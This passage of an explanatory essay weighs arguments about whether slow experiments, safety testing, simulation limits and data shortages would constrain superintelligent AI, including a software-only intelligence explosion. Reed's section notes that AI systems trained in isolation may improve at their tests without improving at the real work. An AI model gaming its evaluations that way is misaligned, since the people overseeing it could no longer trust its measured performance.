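Even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long with physical tests as with digital ones, though the physical problem was also somewhat more complicated. In an easier problem with few useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was less than twice as fast as the regular one, because there were few wasted tests to avoid. Luuk concludes that predictions of a sudden leap in physical technology face a dilemma, because superintelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and a hard search in the physical world unavoidably involves slow tests.

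The ninefold ceiling depends on Luuk's choice of 0.1 and 0.9. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one whose β was 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100. More importantly, he assumed that a test takes the same time whoever designs it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Luuk calls this his strongest assumption. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, but notes that someone must develop and check the instruments first. That is true, but the developers only have to do this work once, and it may then save time on thousands of tests.

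The result also depends on the rule that tests run one at a time. The agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed only about nine physical tests. If none of them had depended on another, nine laboratories could have finished in 100 units of time instead of 902. The simulation shows what follows if tests have a fixed length and happen in sequence, but not how often real research is like that.

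### Learning to drive and proving it is safe

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. In both cases, a better system could collect better data, which engineers could use to improve it further. This process took only hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how quickly their developers could expand each round of testing.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group, which forecasts very rapid progress in AI, infers that self-driving cars took decades mainly because their software learned inefficiently. It sees no reason why future systems should learn as inefficiently as today's, or why their efficiency should stop at the human level.

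This is a good reply to the claim that driving takes decades to learn, although a teenager has already spent 16 years seeing how people and objects move. But learning to drive is different from proving that a driver is safe. If people have about one fatal crash every 80 million miles, a fleet of cars would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Better learning might make the cars safer, but it wouldn't change that number. Ten thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would cover the distance in about three months, if they were allowed on the road before being proven safe. Minor crashes are more common and would give earlier evidence, provided they were a good guide to fatal ones.

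Narayanan and Kapoor think similar limits apply to new drugs and economic policies, because testing them means experimenting on people. They doubt societies will let such experiments expand quickly just to help AI learn, and they don't think societies should.

### Can simulations replace experiments?

AlphaZero's practice games followed the real rules of chess. The physical world also follows rules, so perhaps an AI could practise in a simulation of it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examines this idea in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI.

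Lee accepts that simulation works for some simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained software in a simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the software then did it with a real hand, though with some caveats. Driving was harder. By 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. When he wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but had trouble following directions from police officers. To simulate an officer accurately, Waymo would have had to simulate the officer's brain. Its simulator was also only as good as it was because Waymo had real driving data to check it against.

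Some situations offer hardly any data of this kind. China could simulate an invasion of Taiwan, Lee says, but it couldn't hold practice invasions to check the simulation. It also wouldn't know the soldiers' morale or what weapons Taiwan had kept secret.

Lee's other example is a rocket. Nobody can simulate every atom in one, so engineers have to decide which details to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. If they know that fuel can slosh in a tank and push the rocket off course, they can include this in the simulation, but they could also design a better tank. They are likely to leave out the failures they haven't thought of.

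This goes a little too far. A simulation based on the laws of fluid motion would show the fuel sloshing even if no engineer had expected it. A good model can also predict a lot from limited data, as AlphaFold did from its laboratory measurements. People do have to check each new kind of simulation against the real thing at the real thing's own speed, as Kelly says, but once they trust it, they needn't repeat the check for every prediction.

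Knowing when to trust it is hard. Reed expects AI systems that train in isolation to get better at their tests without getting much better at the work itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He cites a programming benchmark on which the people in charge of the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for an early warning.

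Reed also thinks that some data cannot exist in advance. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so in his view no simulator could contain those choices. He compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and his plans fail within minutes against real opponents. The comparison shows how hard it is to predict other people, but a better player would presumably make better plans. An AI could also learn a good deal from customers' past purchases.

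### What parallel work can and cannot do

Running many experiments at once helps most when they don't depend on each other. Luuk argues that it often produces more results without producing the decisive one any sooner.

Adding patients to a drug trial can speed up some findings but not others. If a drug starts to prevent heart attacks immediately, doubling the number of patients can roughly halve the length of the trial, because about the same number of heart attacks will occur in half the time. But if the drug causes liver damage after five years, nobody will see it in a six-month trial, however many patients take part. Researchers might find an earlier warning sign, or predict the damage from the drug's chemistry, but they would need evidence that the sign or prediction was reliable.

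### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He doesn't believe it would transform the world within days, but he finds it just as implausible that it would make little difference.

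He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and science may likewise gain little from extra intelligence once something else it needs is in short supply. He names five things that could limit what intelligence achieves.

| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace |
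| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

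Amodei expects all of these except physical laws to become less restrictive over time, because AI could help people get round them. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, help build a bigger particle accelerator or make clinical trials more efficient. At first, though, the country of geniuses would spend a lot of time waiting.

Biology is his main example. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique such as gene editing. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and concludes that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The AI he describes would design experiments, control laboratory robots and tell people which tests to run, as well as analyse existing data.

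He thinks talent is what's missing, for several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

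The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because missed opportunities are easy to spot afterwards. Biologists knew thousands of other odd facts about bacteria in the 1980s, and even a very intelligent researcher might not have known which to pursue. But an AI running as millions of copies could pursue a great many of them.

By Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times as fast only if the steps that nobody can shorten take up at most a tenth of its present length. Trials take up seven years of the ten-year drug programme, far more than a tenth. Biology as a whole could still speed up tenfold if ten times as many projects ran at once, though each would take as long as before and the extra results would arrive only after an initial wait. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on running many more projects in parallel, much shorter trials, or both.

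One critic in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* finds Amodei too cautious. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but with less effect after a certain point because of other limits. The critic doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these limits can't be bypassed.

### An intelligence explosion with little new data

Davidson mainly asks whether a shortage of data would stop a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and keep improving their own algorithms without many more computer chips. Most experiments would run inside data centres, so slow biological processes wouldn't delay them. Better algorithms also let a system reach the same ability with less data, so the process might not need much more data than AI companies already have.

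Davidson expects a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on physical ones too, even if the trained network itself would need new training. He is answering the objection that an AI developed in a data centre would be bad at unfamiliar work outside it, which he says confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound.

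Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm without trying it on a wide range of real problems. Davidson thinks digital tasks are already varied enough for most of this work. Researchers could develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, see whether it quickly learned accounting software or an online game, and then check it on a few physical tasks. But even an excellent learning algorithm needs experience to learn from. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered Go only because it could play millions of games.

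Davidson does expect data problems to slow the explosion in two ways. Today's AI systems understand current research methods partly because people have written so much about them. When an AI invents a new method, there are no textbooks or tutorials on it, so the next AI will find it harder to learn. AI companies also improve their systems with examples from human experts, but once the systems are better than the experts, the systems will have to produce better examples themselves. He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

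He argues that the explosion would still accelerate because each step would face about the same handicap. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still gets faster. But if each instead needs an extra six-month experiment, they take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later improvement can take less than six months.

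Benthall uses a simple model from Bostrom to show another way that acceleration could fail. If I is the machine's intelligence, then

rate of improvement = effort / resistance.

Suppose the effort is aI, proportional to the machine's intelligence I. If the resistance is a constant k, the rate of progress is aI/k and intelligence grows exponentially. Davidson's handicap is like making k 50% larger, which slows the growth but leaves it exponential. If the resistance instead rises with intelligence and equals cI, the rate is always a/c, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year and there is no explosion.

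Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Software research has fewer unavoidable delays than medicine, which supports Davidson's case, but its experiments need computing power. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the explosion from accelerating, even if a shortage of data would not.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Experiments and experience could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can test whether learning algorithms developed on digital tasks work on physical ones. They can count how many of the experiments behind past discoveries turned out to be unnecessary, or check how often a quick laboratory measure correctly predicts the result of a long trial. As AI companies make better offers for other companies' data, it should become clear whether those companies will share it.

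Other disagreements are partly about what counts as a limit. Suppose a superintelligence cut the ten-year drug programme to two years, all spent on trials. Kelly could say that experiments still determined how long the programme took. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all the same facts but call the need for experiments a weak constraint, because the programme was five times as fast. Similarly, Kelly's claim that little would happen on the first day is compatible with Amodei's claim that biology could advance by a century in ten years.

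Another reason Luuk and Amodei reach different conclusions is that they have different AIs in mind. Luuk treats access to laboratories as a form of control, separate from intelligence, and would say that an AI's intelligence is of limited use without that access. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to direct experiments, so he assumes that it has access.
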